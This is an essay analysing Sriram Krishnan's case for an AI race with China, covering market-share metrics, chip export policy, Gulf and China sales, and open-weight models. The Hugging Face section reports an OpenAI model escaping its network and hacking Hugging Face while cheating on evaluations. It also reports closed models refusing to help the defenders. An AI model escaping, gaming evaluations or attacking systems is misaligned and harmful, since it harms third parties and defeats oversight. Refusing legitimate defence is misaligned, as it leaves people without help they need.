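# Sriram Krishnan's case that America must win the AI race against China

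## Who Krishnan is and what he says is at stake

Sriram Krishnan is an American technology investor who served as Senior White House Policy Advisor on artificial intelligence from January 2025 to the end of June 2026. He argues that the United States is in a race with China over AI, that losing it would be catastrophic, and that America wins by building fast and by getting the rest of the world to use American chips and models. He helped make that argument federal policy as a main drafter of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. Some of his critics doubt that such a race exists. Others believe it does but favor a very different strategy, mainly keeping advanced chips from China.

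Krishnan moved to the United States from India in 2007 and became a citizen in 2016, according to 金融界's *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance portal. He held product jobs at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter. At Microsoft he did early work on the cloud service Azure, and at Facebook he helped expand the mobile advertising business. In 2021 he joined Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and two years later he opened its London office. At the White House he worked under David Sacks, the investor who ran AI and cryptocurrency policy until March 2026. Krishnan's job included working on export policy with the Commerce Department and talking with allied governments that wanted American chips.

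When Krishnan announced his departure, The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reported a planned institution for AI policy. In late July he told the lawyer John Quinn, on the Law, disrupted podcast episode *Inside White House AI Policy*, that he would stay "mysterious and vague" about what came next. In October, The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* reported his plan for a venture fund. 金融界 added that Krishnan would be the sole general partner and that the fund would invest in American AI companies, with national security and cybersecurity first, to strengthen the American lead. He hoped to start investing by the end of the year.

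### The terms he uses

The AI stack is the set of layers that AI runs on, with chips at the bottom, then data centres, then models, then the applications people use. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, each about a word or part of a word, and companies commonly charge by the token. Training builds the model, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Inference uses chips and electricity for as long as people use the model.

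A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An open-weight model is one that lets anyone download, run and alter its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Krishnan calls such models "open source". Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Biden administration placed sweeping controls on sales of both to China in October 2022.

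### What losing would mean

In autumn 2025, Krishnan said on *The Shawn Ryan Show*, a long-form podcast hosted by a former Navy SEAL, that losing the race would have "catastrophic" consequences. He gave equal importance to a second duty, ensuring that AI benefits every American.

Krishnan described to Quinn how the "catastrophic" damage to national security could come about. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic told the administration that it had a new model, Mythos, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A bank or a power company can use such a model to find and repair its own flaws, but an attacker who gets it first can use those flaws to break in. Microsoft and Apple can probably look after themselves, but Krishnan recalled Vice President JD Vance asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana. Krishnan said the people who defend such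 systems should see the model "maybe a few days before the people who wish us harm do."

This is a real argument with a mechanism, but Krishnan leaves its connection to the race implicit. Anthropic warned Washington, and a Chinese laboratory that got there first presumably would not. That is plausible, and it gives the United States a good reason to want its own companies at the frontier. But it doesn't fully support his case. His list of adversaries includes "a 17-year-old script kiddie somewhere in Eastern Europe", who remains a threat whichever country wins. And a head start of days or weeks with the most capable model is what protects the water plant. Krishnan measures victory by the share of the world's AI that runs on American technology, which does little to protect it.

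His economic claims are less well supported. When Quinn asked whether America was really ahead, Krishnan asked which models Quinn and his clients used, and which AI companies were the most highly capitalised, offering OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia as answers. This is fair evidence that American companies lead, but it doesn't show what the lead is worth to an American who owns no shares in them. Krishnan may be right that Silicon Valley's success is the country's success, but in *Law, disrupted* he asserts this without arguing for it.

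The same gap affects the second duty. The closest he came to addressing it with Quinn was a list of protections that the administration wants in a national AI law, which he called the four Cs: creators, communities near data centres, children, and censorship. These would shield people from certain harms but would not spread the gains. The Action Plan does somewhat better. It names American workers as one of its principles and recommends training in AI skills, retraining for people whose jobs disappear, and federal study of AI's effect on employment.

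Krishnan rejects a premise of the more familiar argument that coming second would be a catastrophe. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the race idea from a publication that covers AI policy, describes the beliefs that support this argument, which spread among officials in the Biden years: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, is close, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever has it first will gain a dominance that nobody can later undo. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven ..."

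Without it, the word is harder to justify. If AI is an ordinary general-purpose technology, like electricity, then falling behind in it costs a country exports, jobs and influence, and perhaps some military strength. Those losses are heavy, but countries have recovered from similar ones. By July 2026 Krishnan sounded more urgent, telling Quinn that the models were on an exponential path and that the next 18 months to two years would be critical. That is close to the outlook he had earlier dismissed, and it would support stronger language about the stakes. He did not say whether he had changed his mind about AGI.

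### The programme and the Action Plan

Krishnan's response to these stakes is a three-part plan: build data centres and the power supply to run them, free American companies to innovate, and get the world to use the American stack. He described essentially the same plan to Quinn a month after leaving office. He sums up the part about innovation with a line he credits to Sacks, "let Silicon Valley cook".

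Krishnan illustrates the part about the rest of the world with a story from his first two weeks in the job, when he went to the AI summit in Paris and spent a day with ambassadors. Many of them were angry that Washington would not sell their countries something an American teenager could get. He told Quinn that Trump fixed this in the first few weeks by rescinding an executive order. The chronology is off. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day, but the limits that angered allies came mainly from the diffusion rule, a separate regulation of January 2025 that sorted countries into tiers for access to American AI chips. The administration did not drop that rule until May.

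The text of the Action Plan matches his summary in outline. Its first line declares that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and its introduction has it that whoever builds the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. That sentence is the whole theory of the stakes, and the drafters state it without much defence. Three pillars follow:

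- **Accelerate AI Innovation** covers the removal of federal rules, pressure on states with burdensome AI laws, support for open-weight models, and faster adoption of AI in government, above all at the Pentagon.
- **Build American AI Infrastructure** covers quicker permits for data centres, a larger electricity grid and domestic chip manufacturing. It also covers the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so the worry about the Indiana water plant has a place in the plan.
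- **Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security** covers the export of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications, to allies.

Krishnan's summary leaves out more of the third pillar than of the others. Besides sales to allies, the pillar calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on chips, closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and pressing allies to adopt matching restrictions. It also calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. The slogan "The world on the American stack" covers the sales but omits the restrictions, even though the document treats keeping some technology away from China as part of winning.

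Krishnan told Quinn that the plan has a lot in it about risk. The text partly supports this. It recommends research into how models work internally and how to control them, and it has a section on biosecurity. But these are recommendations to agencies, and the plan's first instruction to government is to stop obstructing AI development.

### Where the race idea came from

Krishnan told Quinn that the Biden administration had "purely focused on existential risks", which suggests that the contest with China began when he and Sacks arrived. Transformer traces it back to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, alarming American defence and technology circles. That same year, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions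 in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Others soon found the argument useful. When Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in 2018 about Facebook's handling of user data, he warned that limits on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, urged the Pentagon to spend more to counter China. Its AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the firm where Krishnan was then a partner, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation.

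By then the idea was well established in government too. Axios reporters who interviewed Biden's senior officials as they left office found that every background conversation came back to China. So Krishnan disagrees with his predecessors mostly about method. He wants to win by selling, whereas they tried to win by cutting off China's supply of chips.

Krishnan also faces the charge that the race story serves the industry he came from. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, and the site warned Californians that the bill would hand the lead to China. In 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to back candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that it says help China. An investor in AI companies would ask for lighter regulation, faster permits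 and open export markets in any case. The Next Web asked whether Krishnan's next venture would preserve the firm's access to the White House. His fund strengthens the charge, because he now stands to make money if American AI companies prosper. He would not be the first to base an investment thesis on the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay on beating China to AGI and soon afterwards started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

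An argument can benefit the people who make it and still be true, so none of this makes Krishnan wrong. Transformer grants that some of the people who make his argument are "true believers with legitimate concerns". The critics have backers too, and rejecting arguments because of who funds them would rule out most arguments on both sides. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funded think tanks that shaped Biden's policy and has close links to Anthropic.

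People's interests seem to affect which policies they draw from the AI race more than whether they believe in it. Anthropic and Nvidia both accept that America is in a rivalry with China, but each favours the policy that suits its business. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that Washington should restrict China's access to chips. Nvidia, which sells chips, argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Krishnan therefore needs to defend his programme separately, even to someone who agrees that America is in a race.

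Transformer's more substantial objection is that China may not be running the race Washington imagines. Its main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. The plan aims to work AI into every industry, lift the economy and cope with an ageing population. The latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths to general AI, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would require. This is good evidence against the fear that China is racing to build AGI, but it is weaker against Krishnan's argument. He has said that AGI is not imminent, and the contest he describes is over whose technology people end up using. A rival government trying to spread its own AI through every industry fits that description fairly well.

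## Market share as the measure of winning

At a Politico conference in Washington on 16 September 2025, Krishnan argued that the world should run on American technology, "Not Chinese models or Chinese chips", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). At another conference the next day, he summed up how he would judge who is winning: "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports that he suggested calculating that share by counting tokens at inference.

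To his credit, Krishnan says what winning the AI race would mean, which most people who talk about the race never do. Counting tokens also has an advantage over counting chip sales, because a chip that has been sold may be sitting unused in a warehouse. But it is hard to decide whose tokens they are.

Take an invented example in which the whole world uses 100 units of tokens:

| Units of use | Models | Chips |
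|---|---|---|
| 60 | American | American |
| 25 | Chinese open-weight | American |
| 15 | Chinese | Chinese |

America has 85% of the chip layer and 60% of the model layer, and either number could be called its market share. Nvidia would care about the 85% and OpenAI about the 60%. Krishnan wants the world to use the whole American stack, which suggests counting only the 60%, but that leaves out the 25% that uses American chips without American models. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, models and applications. Market share should be divided the same way, because a policy can raise America's share of one layer while lowering its share of another.

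Market share is also hard to measure. Axios calls the metric aspirational and notes that Chinese use would be especially difficult to track. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately without reporting their usage. Even estimates of the world total are very rough. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* put demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

Public counts cover only part of the market. Activant Capital, an investment firm, estimates that OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, handles 5–10% of the world's tokens. Fireworks, a company that hosts models, claims to process about nine times as many tokens as OpenRouter, according to Activant. If both figures were right, Fireworks would process 45–90% of the world's tokens, which is hard to believe, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

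Tokens also differ in value. If one model needs twice as many tokens as another to finish a task, that task counts twice as much toward its share. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a podcast episode from summer 2026, the host Sebastian Mallaby said that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, seemed cheap per token but not per task. The two countries could therefore rank differently if share were measured by completed tasks or money spent.

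### From American chips to American models

TBPN Digest's *Sriram Krishnan (White House AI Adviser) breaks down the US-UAE AI acceleration* (2025) summarises a May 2025 interview in which Krishnan described how he expects American technology to spread. An allied country spends heavily on American chips. Its developers tune models to run well on those chips, then build applications around those models. Switching to a Chinese supplier would then mean redoing work at every layer, so customers stay with American suppliers. Chinese companies lose those customers and the revenue that would have paid for better products.

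He drew a comparison with Microsoft Windows and Office, which companies found harder to leave the longer they used them. He also had in mind 5G, the mobile network technology in which China's Huawei won customers around the world. This time, he argued, America starts ahead and can tie countries to its technology before the Chinese alternatives mature.

The Windows comparison works better for chips than for models. Windows kept its users partly because programs written for it didn't run on other systems. Nvidia has a similar advantage, since developers write code for its software tools and need time and money to move that code to Huawei's chips. But an application typically sends text to a model and gets text back, so its developer can often switch models with modest changes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in May 2025 that AI has remarkably little lock-in, that nobody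 needs to match their models to their chips, and that AI tools will make switching easier.

The evidence since then mostly supports him on models. Mallaby and his guest Jordan Schneider, founder of the newsletter ChinaTalk, discussed American cloud companies serving Chinese open-weight models to their customers. These customers correspond to the 25 units in the example. They use American chips, as Krishnan wanted, but with Chinese models instead of the American ones that were supposed to follow.

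The administration has also stopped presenting lock-in as a goal, at least to the countries it wants as customers. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, said America was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in", according to MeriTalk. He announced a National Champions Initiative, which would include partner countries' AI companies in American export packages, and encouraged those countries to adopt the best technology available while their companies developed their own.

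That is probably a better sales pitch than telling a foreign minister that leaving will be expensive, but it gives up part of what Krishnan was counting on. If the champions succeed, Indian or French models will replace some American ones. America would lose market share, but it might be content with that, since the customers wouldn't be using Chinese models.

Kratsios paired the initiative with practical help. Several federal agencies and a new World Bank fund would help poorer countries pay for the stack. A Tech Corps within the Peace Corps would send up to 5,000 American volunteers and advisers abroad over five years.

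### Sales to allies and the Gulf

Before the administration could sell widely to allies, it had to deal with the diffusion rule. The rule left a small group of close allies largely unrestricted, capped the number of advanced chips that most other countries could buy, and continued to block sales to China and other adversaries. Some of the capped countries, such as Poland and Portugal, were NATO members, so the ambassadors who complained to Krishnan in Paris had a real grievance.

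Biden's executive order on AI, which Krishnan seemed to have in mind on *Law, disrupted*, dealt largely with safety testing, reporting and the government's own use of AI. The caps came from a Commerce Department regulation, most of which was due to take effect on 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the department announced that it was dropping the regulation. The ambassadors met Krishnan in February, when the caps that angered them were mostly not yet in force, although older licensing rules already limited sales to some countries.

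Confusing the two doesn't weaken his argument that the limits were bad policy. But the Commerce Department had no replacement ready when it dropped the rule, which left unresolved how to stop chips sold abroad from reaching Chinese buyers.

Krishnan's main example of the new approach was an agreement with the United Arab Emirates, reached during Trump's Gulf trip that same month. TBPN Digest summarises the terms as he described them:

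- For every megawatt of data-centre capacity that Gulf investors build abroad, they must fund a matching megawatt in the United States.
- American companies will run, host and maintain the vast majority of the chips.
- Physical checks on every chip should make smuggling impractical, and controls on remote access should stop companies from "countries of concern" from using the chips over the internet.

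Any American company that accepted the security terms could take part, including newer cloud providers such as CoreWeave. Gulf customers mostly wanted inference, for uses such as healthcare, education, and oil and gas processing. Krishnan called the deal a template for other deals.

This is a fairly sensible way to gain market share. The Gulf has money and energy, and American operators would keep day-to-day control of most of the hardware. Its safety depends on how well the checks work, which is hard to judge from a government adviser's description of the terms.

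Mowshowitz thought the administration had chosen the wrong partners. He agreed that several countries in the middle tier deserved better treatment, and he wanted American software used as widely as possible. But he argued that Washington should put NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia first. He did not consider the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar reliable allies, and he expected them to use their data centres to extract concessions. He also warned that chips sold to Malaysia were being used to serve China.

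Later events seem to support his warning about Malaysia. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls. Megaspeed also rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Renting lets a customer in China use a chip that never leaves Malaysia, and the older controls, which applied to physical exports, did not clearly cover such rentals.

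On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close the gap (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need additional licences, because the department sees a higher risk of diversion there.

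The administration is again treating countries differently, eighteen months after dropping a rule that did so. The new list is far shorter, and most allies have no reason to object to it. But by adopting it, the administration concedes part of the case for the old rule, that selling to friendly countries can supply China too. None of this shows that the UAE deal has led to leaks to China. If anything, it suggests that Krishnan was right to stress remote access there, and that the same protection should have come sooner elsewhere.

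### Sales to China

Selling chips to China itself is harder to reconcile with a plan to beat it. The argument began over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to meet American export limits. The administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. It also required chipmakers to give the government a cut of their sales to China.

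Krishnan defended the H20 sales at the Politico conference by saying that the chips were old and the quantities small. "We're not giving them our best," he said. Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, would stay off limits. For comparison, he said Elon Musk alone planned to have a million Blackwell chips running by early 2026. He added that limited exports also helped American companies defend their share of the world market against Huawei. The next day, he argued that every sale Nvidia makes in China denies Huawei revenue and so slows its development.

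Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had argued the opposite on the same stage earlier that afternoon. He said that even older American chips help Chinese companies improve their models, and that better Chinese models take market share from American ones.

The invented example shows how both men could be right. If Chinese companies replace all their Chinese chips with American ones, America's share of the chip layer rises from 85% to 100%. If the better hardware then shifts 10 units of use from American models to Chinese ones, America's share of the model layer falls from 60% to 50%. The White House would see a gain if it tracked chips and a loss if it tracked models.

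The Chinese government had just told the country's large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, which complicated matters for both of them. Axios suggested that Krishnan's argument may have helped persuade the government to do this. If buying American chips weakens Huawei, a government that wants a strong Huawei has good reason to forbid the purchases.

After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much better chip than the H20 and powerful enough to train and run advanced models. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X, and began considering applications case by case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), exporters had to show that the sales wouldn't reduce supply for American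 customers, that the buyers had compliance and screening procedures, and that the chips had undergone independent testing in the United States.

The scale of the approvals became public on 19 November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced the release of normally confidential records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By 11 May the department had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips requested for companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Pentagon has identified all of these companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

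Accounts differ on how careful the review was. Nvidia said it took more than half a year and imposed strict conditions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

The records list these chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, but did not explain why. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that about 600,000 H200s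 were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Krishnan's defence of the H20 applies only partly to the H200. The H200 is a generation behind Blackwell, so America was still not selling its best. But Nvidia had built the H20 to stay under the export limits, while the H200 is a powerful chip that the United States was previously expected to refuse. Approvals also came to nearly 880,000 chips, not far short of Musk's million, which Krishnan had used to show how small China's allotment was, although Musk's chips were better. Far fewer reached mainland China, largely because of Chinese import policy.

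The Huawei argument has fared worst. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese chipmakers were already taking over their home market when the first H200s arrived in August. He also reported that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their licensed chips, up to 100,000 each, outside the mainland. That arrangement is close to the worst case for Krishnan, because the Chinese companies get American computing power abroad while Huawei faces less American competition at home.

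The government's cut makes the policy even harder to defend. Axios pointed out in 2025 that if money helps Chinese companies build faster, it also helps American companies do so, and the White House was taking some of the American companies' money. The H200 arrangement came with a 25% tariff on the chips, which pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. On $2.4 billion of sales, that would be about $600 million if the tariff applied to the full sale price. The tariff doesn't help Nvidia compete with Huawei, though it may be a reasonable price for permission to export.

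Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described growing support for limits on chip sales to China, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). That would put Krishnan's 2025 position into law but leave open whether the H200 can be sold there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older chips needed no further restrictions.

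### Revenue or computing power

Mowshowitz's main objection was to the choice of market share as the goal. He argued that America's future depends on who has the computing power, and that it matters much less who earns money from making chips. The reason to slow China's chip industry is to keep China short of computing power. If America slows that industry by selling China chips, China has the computing power anyway. (He disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares, so this was not an argument in his own financial interest.)

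Mowshowitz also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it made to Western buyers at a good profit, so each one sent to China was one that America or an ally didn't get. The January licensing rule is meant to address this, but it only protects supply for American customers. He expected the sales to do little harm to Huawei, because China was already pushing chip production as hard as it could and its chipmakers still couldn't meet demand.

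Krishnan's argument depends largely on whether Huawei is short of customers or manufacturing capacity. If it is short of customers, he is right that each Nvidia sale takes revenue the company could have spent on research. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's total computing power. The evidence points mostly to a shortage of capacity. Chinese companies face growing demand for computing power, and Schneider estimated in summer 2026 that the rest of the world led China by about 10 or 12 to 1 in both chip production and access to cloud computing. Huawei should therefore have little trouble finding buyers.

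Krishnan has one good piece of evidence. The Chinese government has held back hundreds of thousands of powerful chips even though its own companies want more computing power. That would be strange unless it believed that imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Krishnan may well be right about what would happen if China bought freely. But his policy needs the Chinese government's cooperation, and the government has less reason to cooperate the stronger his argument is.

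The two sides are also thinking about different periods. Denying Huawei revenue, if it works, pays off over many years as Huawei falls further behind. Computing power helps whoever has it as soon as they switch it on. Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, so he cares more about the near term. Krishnan could once have answered that the contest will be long, but he now sees the next two years or so as critical. Over that period, a working H200 in a Chinese data centre probably helps China more than a lost sale hurts Huawei.

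## His answer to China's progress in models

Krishnan's first task at the White House was to brief officials on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They brought him in on a guest pass in January 2025, a few hours before he was sworn in. He said on *Law, disrupted* that people all the way up to the president wanted to know why DeepSeek's new model was doing so well and whether the company could really build models so cheaply.

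The model, R1, works through a problem in writing before answering, which makes it a reasoning model. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights. In February, R1 briefly matched the best American system, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Business Today (2026) summarised.

Mowshowitz thought Americans had overreacted. He considered R1 a great achievement but a "fast follow", in which DeepSeek quickly reproduced something American companies had already shown to be possible. He estimated that DeepSeek, even at its best, was four to six months behind. He attributed some of the excitement to people misreading the training costs, DeepSeek's app showing users the model's reasoning, and OpenAI keeping its best models behind a paywall. The dates fit his estimate fairly well. OpenAI had previewed its first reasoning model, o1, four months before R1 appeared, although it had released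 the full version only about six weeks before.

### How big a lead

At the Politico conference in September 2025, Krishnan said the administration saw "an insurmountable lead" for America if it built decisively, Broadband Breakfast reported. Ten months later he told Quinn that America was "absolutely in the lead" but that "we don't have a big lead".

Taken literally, these statements are compatible. The first was a forecast that depended on America building, and he made it while talking about the whole stack. The second was about models at one moment. America could have a small lead in models and a much larger one in chips and computing power, and Krishnan also told Quinn that America was ahead in every part of the stack.

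But he seems to have changed his mind about how secure the lead can be. He now says the lead is small because "it turns out" that developers can build open-weight models very close to the frontier. More American data centres would push the frontier forward, but they wouldn't stop competitors from following closely.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models had changed less than his tone. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. In autumn 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing office, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind the best American ones, according to its parent agency, NIST. That November, CAISI reached the same conclusion about Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company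 Moonshot AI. In June 2026, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*.

So America was some months ahead both when Krishnan spoke of an insurmountable lead and when he later called the lead small. Moonshot's next big release, which came out twelve days before he spoke to Quinn, probably had a lot to do with the change in how he described it.

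### Kimi K3 and the case for American open-weight models

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was one of the largest open-weight models ever, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of websites and apps that users see). Arena also ranked it above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text in general. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and K3 cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

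That title goes too far. British and American government testers found that K3 performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models on preliminary tests of hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Krishnan's clearest example of what America stands to lose is about cyberattacks, an area where China had not caught up.

He concentrated on open-weight models, where China's position is stronger. He told Quinn that the Chinese models were "very, very good" and that American ones, such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma, were close but probably not ahead. The government's testers at CAISI (2026) broadly agreed, judging that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, though still behind the leading American models.

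Krishnan thinks companies want open-weight models because they can control them, retrain them for their own purposes, and avoid paying "frontier token margins". A company might pay for a frontier model for its hardest work and run everything else on an open-weight one. He also thinks open-weight models are better for security, because users can examine and change them. He therefore argues that America has to find a way to win in open-weight models too.

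This follows from his measure of victory. In the invented example of 100 units of use, 25 went to Chinese open-weight models on American chips. Those customers have already decided that they don't need a frontier model or don't want to pay for one, so a better closed model from OpenAI wouldn't win many of them back, but a good American open-weight model might.

It is less clear who would build such a model. A laboratory that makes its money by selling access to its models has little reason to give away a close substitute. Nvidia has a better reason, because people who download a free model still need chips to run it. Krishnan mainly told Quinn he hoped that Nvidia and start-ups such as Reflection and Thinking Machines would build one. A policy paper from his former firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is more specific. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026)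 calls for the government to buy open-source tools, fund research on them and give start-ups affordable computing power.

### The Hugging Face example

Krishnan illustrated the need for American open-weight models with an incident from a week earlier. An OpenAI model had got out of the company's network and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models. By his account, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with the leading closed models, but they refused because the requests looked like hacking. It then used a Chinese open-weight model, which "did a great job", though Krishnan would have much preferred an American one.

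OpenAI has confirmed the attack. Its models hacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on OpenAI's internal evaluations, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Krishnan's word is the only evidence for the closed models' refusals and the Chinese model's part in the defence, and he did not name any of these models.

If he has the story right, American safeguards failed a defender when it most needed help. That is a strong argument for giving trusted security teams access to closed models with fewer restrictions, but a weaker one for open weights, because attackers can download the same unrestricted model. The day before Krishnan's interview, Amodei rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

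### How much people use Chinese models

The best-known figures on the use of Chinese models come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and Krishnan's old firm, Andreessen Horowitz. It analysed 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, counting both the tokens users sent and the tokens models produced. It sorted models by where their developers were based, and included Taiwan and Hong Kong with China.

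Chinese open-weight models made up as little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. They averaged about 13% over the year, slightly less than the 13.7% for open-weight models from everywhere else. Closed models from outside China made up 70%.

Ramaswamy and Perault cited the 30% peak, but not the 13% average, to argue that Washington should promote open-source AI. They also wrote that 80% of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. The study counted tokens, not developers, so it doesn't directly contradict this, but Chinese models had only about half of its open-weight tokens. Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in the larger numbers, because the start-ups it backs benefit from cheap models and from government support for them. OpenRouter benefits when customers want a choice of models.

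The dispute over 2025 looks minor next to later figures. In the week that ended on 22 November 2026, six of the nine most popular models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those six processed 111 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%. The other three, all American, processed 19 trillion, or 9%. A year earlier, only one Chinese model had made the top nine.

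This looks like a defeat by Krishnan's own metric. But OpenRouter leaves out most of the places where American models are strongest, including ChatGPT and other consumer apps, the laboratories' direct sales to developers, and the large cloud platforms. One cheap DeepSeek model also accounted for almost a third of all the tokens. Spending on OpenRouter gives a different ranking, at least for writing software, the task that attracts the most money there. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of that spending and the nearest Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1%. American models seem to be winning much of the valuable work, even though most of the tokens go elsewhere.

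### The proposed ban

Besides competing with Chinese AI laboratories, Washington has considered restricting them directly. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that a panel of several agencies had later approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

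Kimi K3 revived the idea of banning Chinese models a month later. Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that officials worried about cybersecurity and about losing America's lead, but that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce on models anyone can download. The officials also considered milder measures, such as limits on government purchases and security warnings.

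The industry mostly opposed a ban. On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter, signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, that defended open-weight models. OpenAI signed it soon afterwards. Anthropic did not, but Amodei also opposed banning open models, calling it protectionist and ineffective. He wanted limits on chip exports, stronger safety testing for all models, and action against distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more capable one.

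Forlini doubted that everyone agreed out of principle. Nvidia had chips to sell. Replit, a coding company that signed the letter, builds on other companies' models and wants them cheap. OpenAI may not want the government deciding which models companies can offer. These suspicions are fair, but a ban would be just as hard to enforce if they were true.

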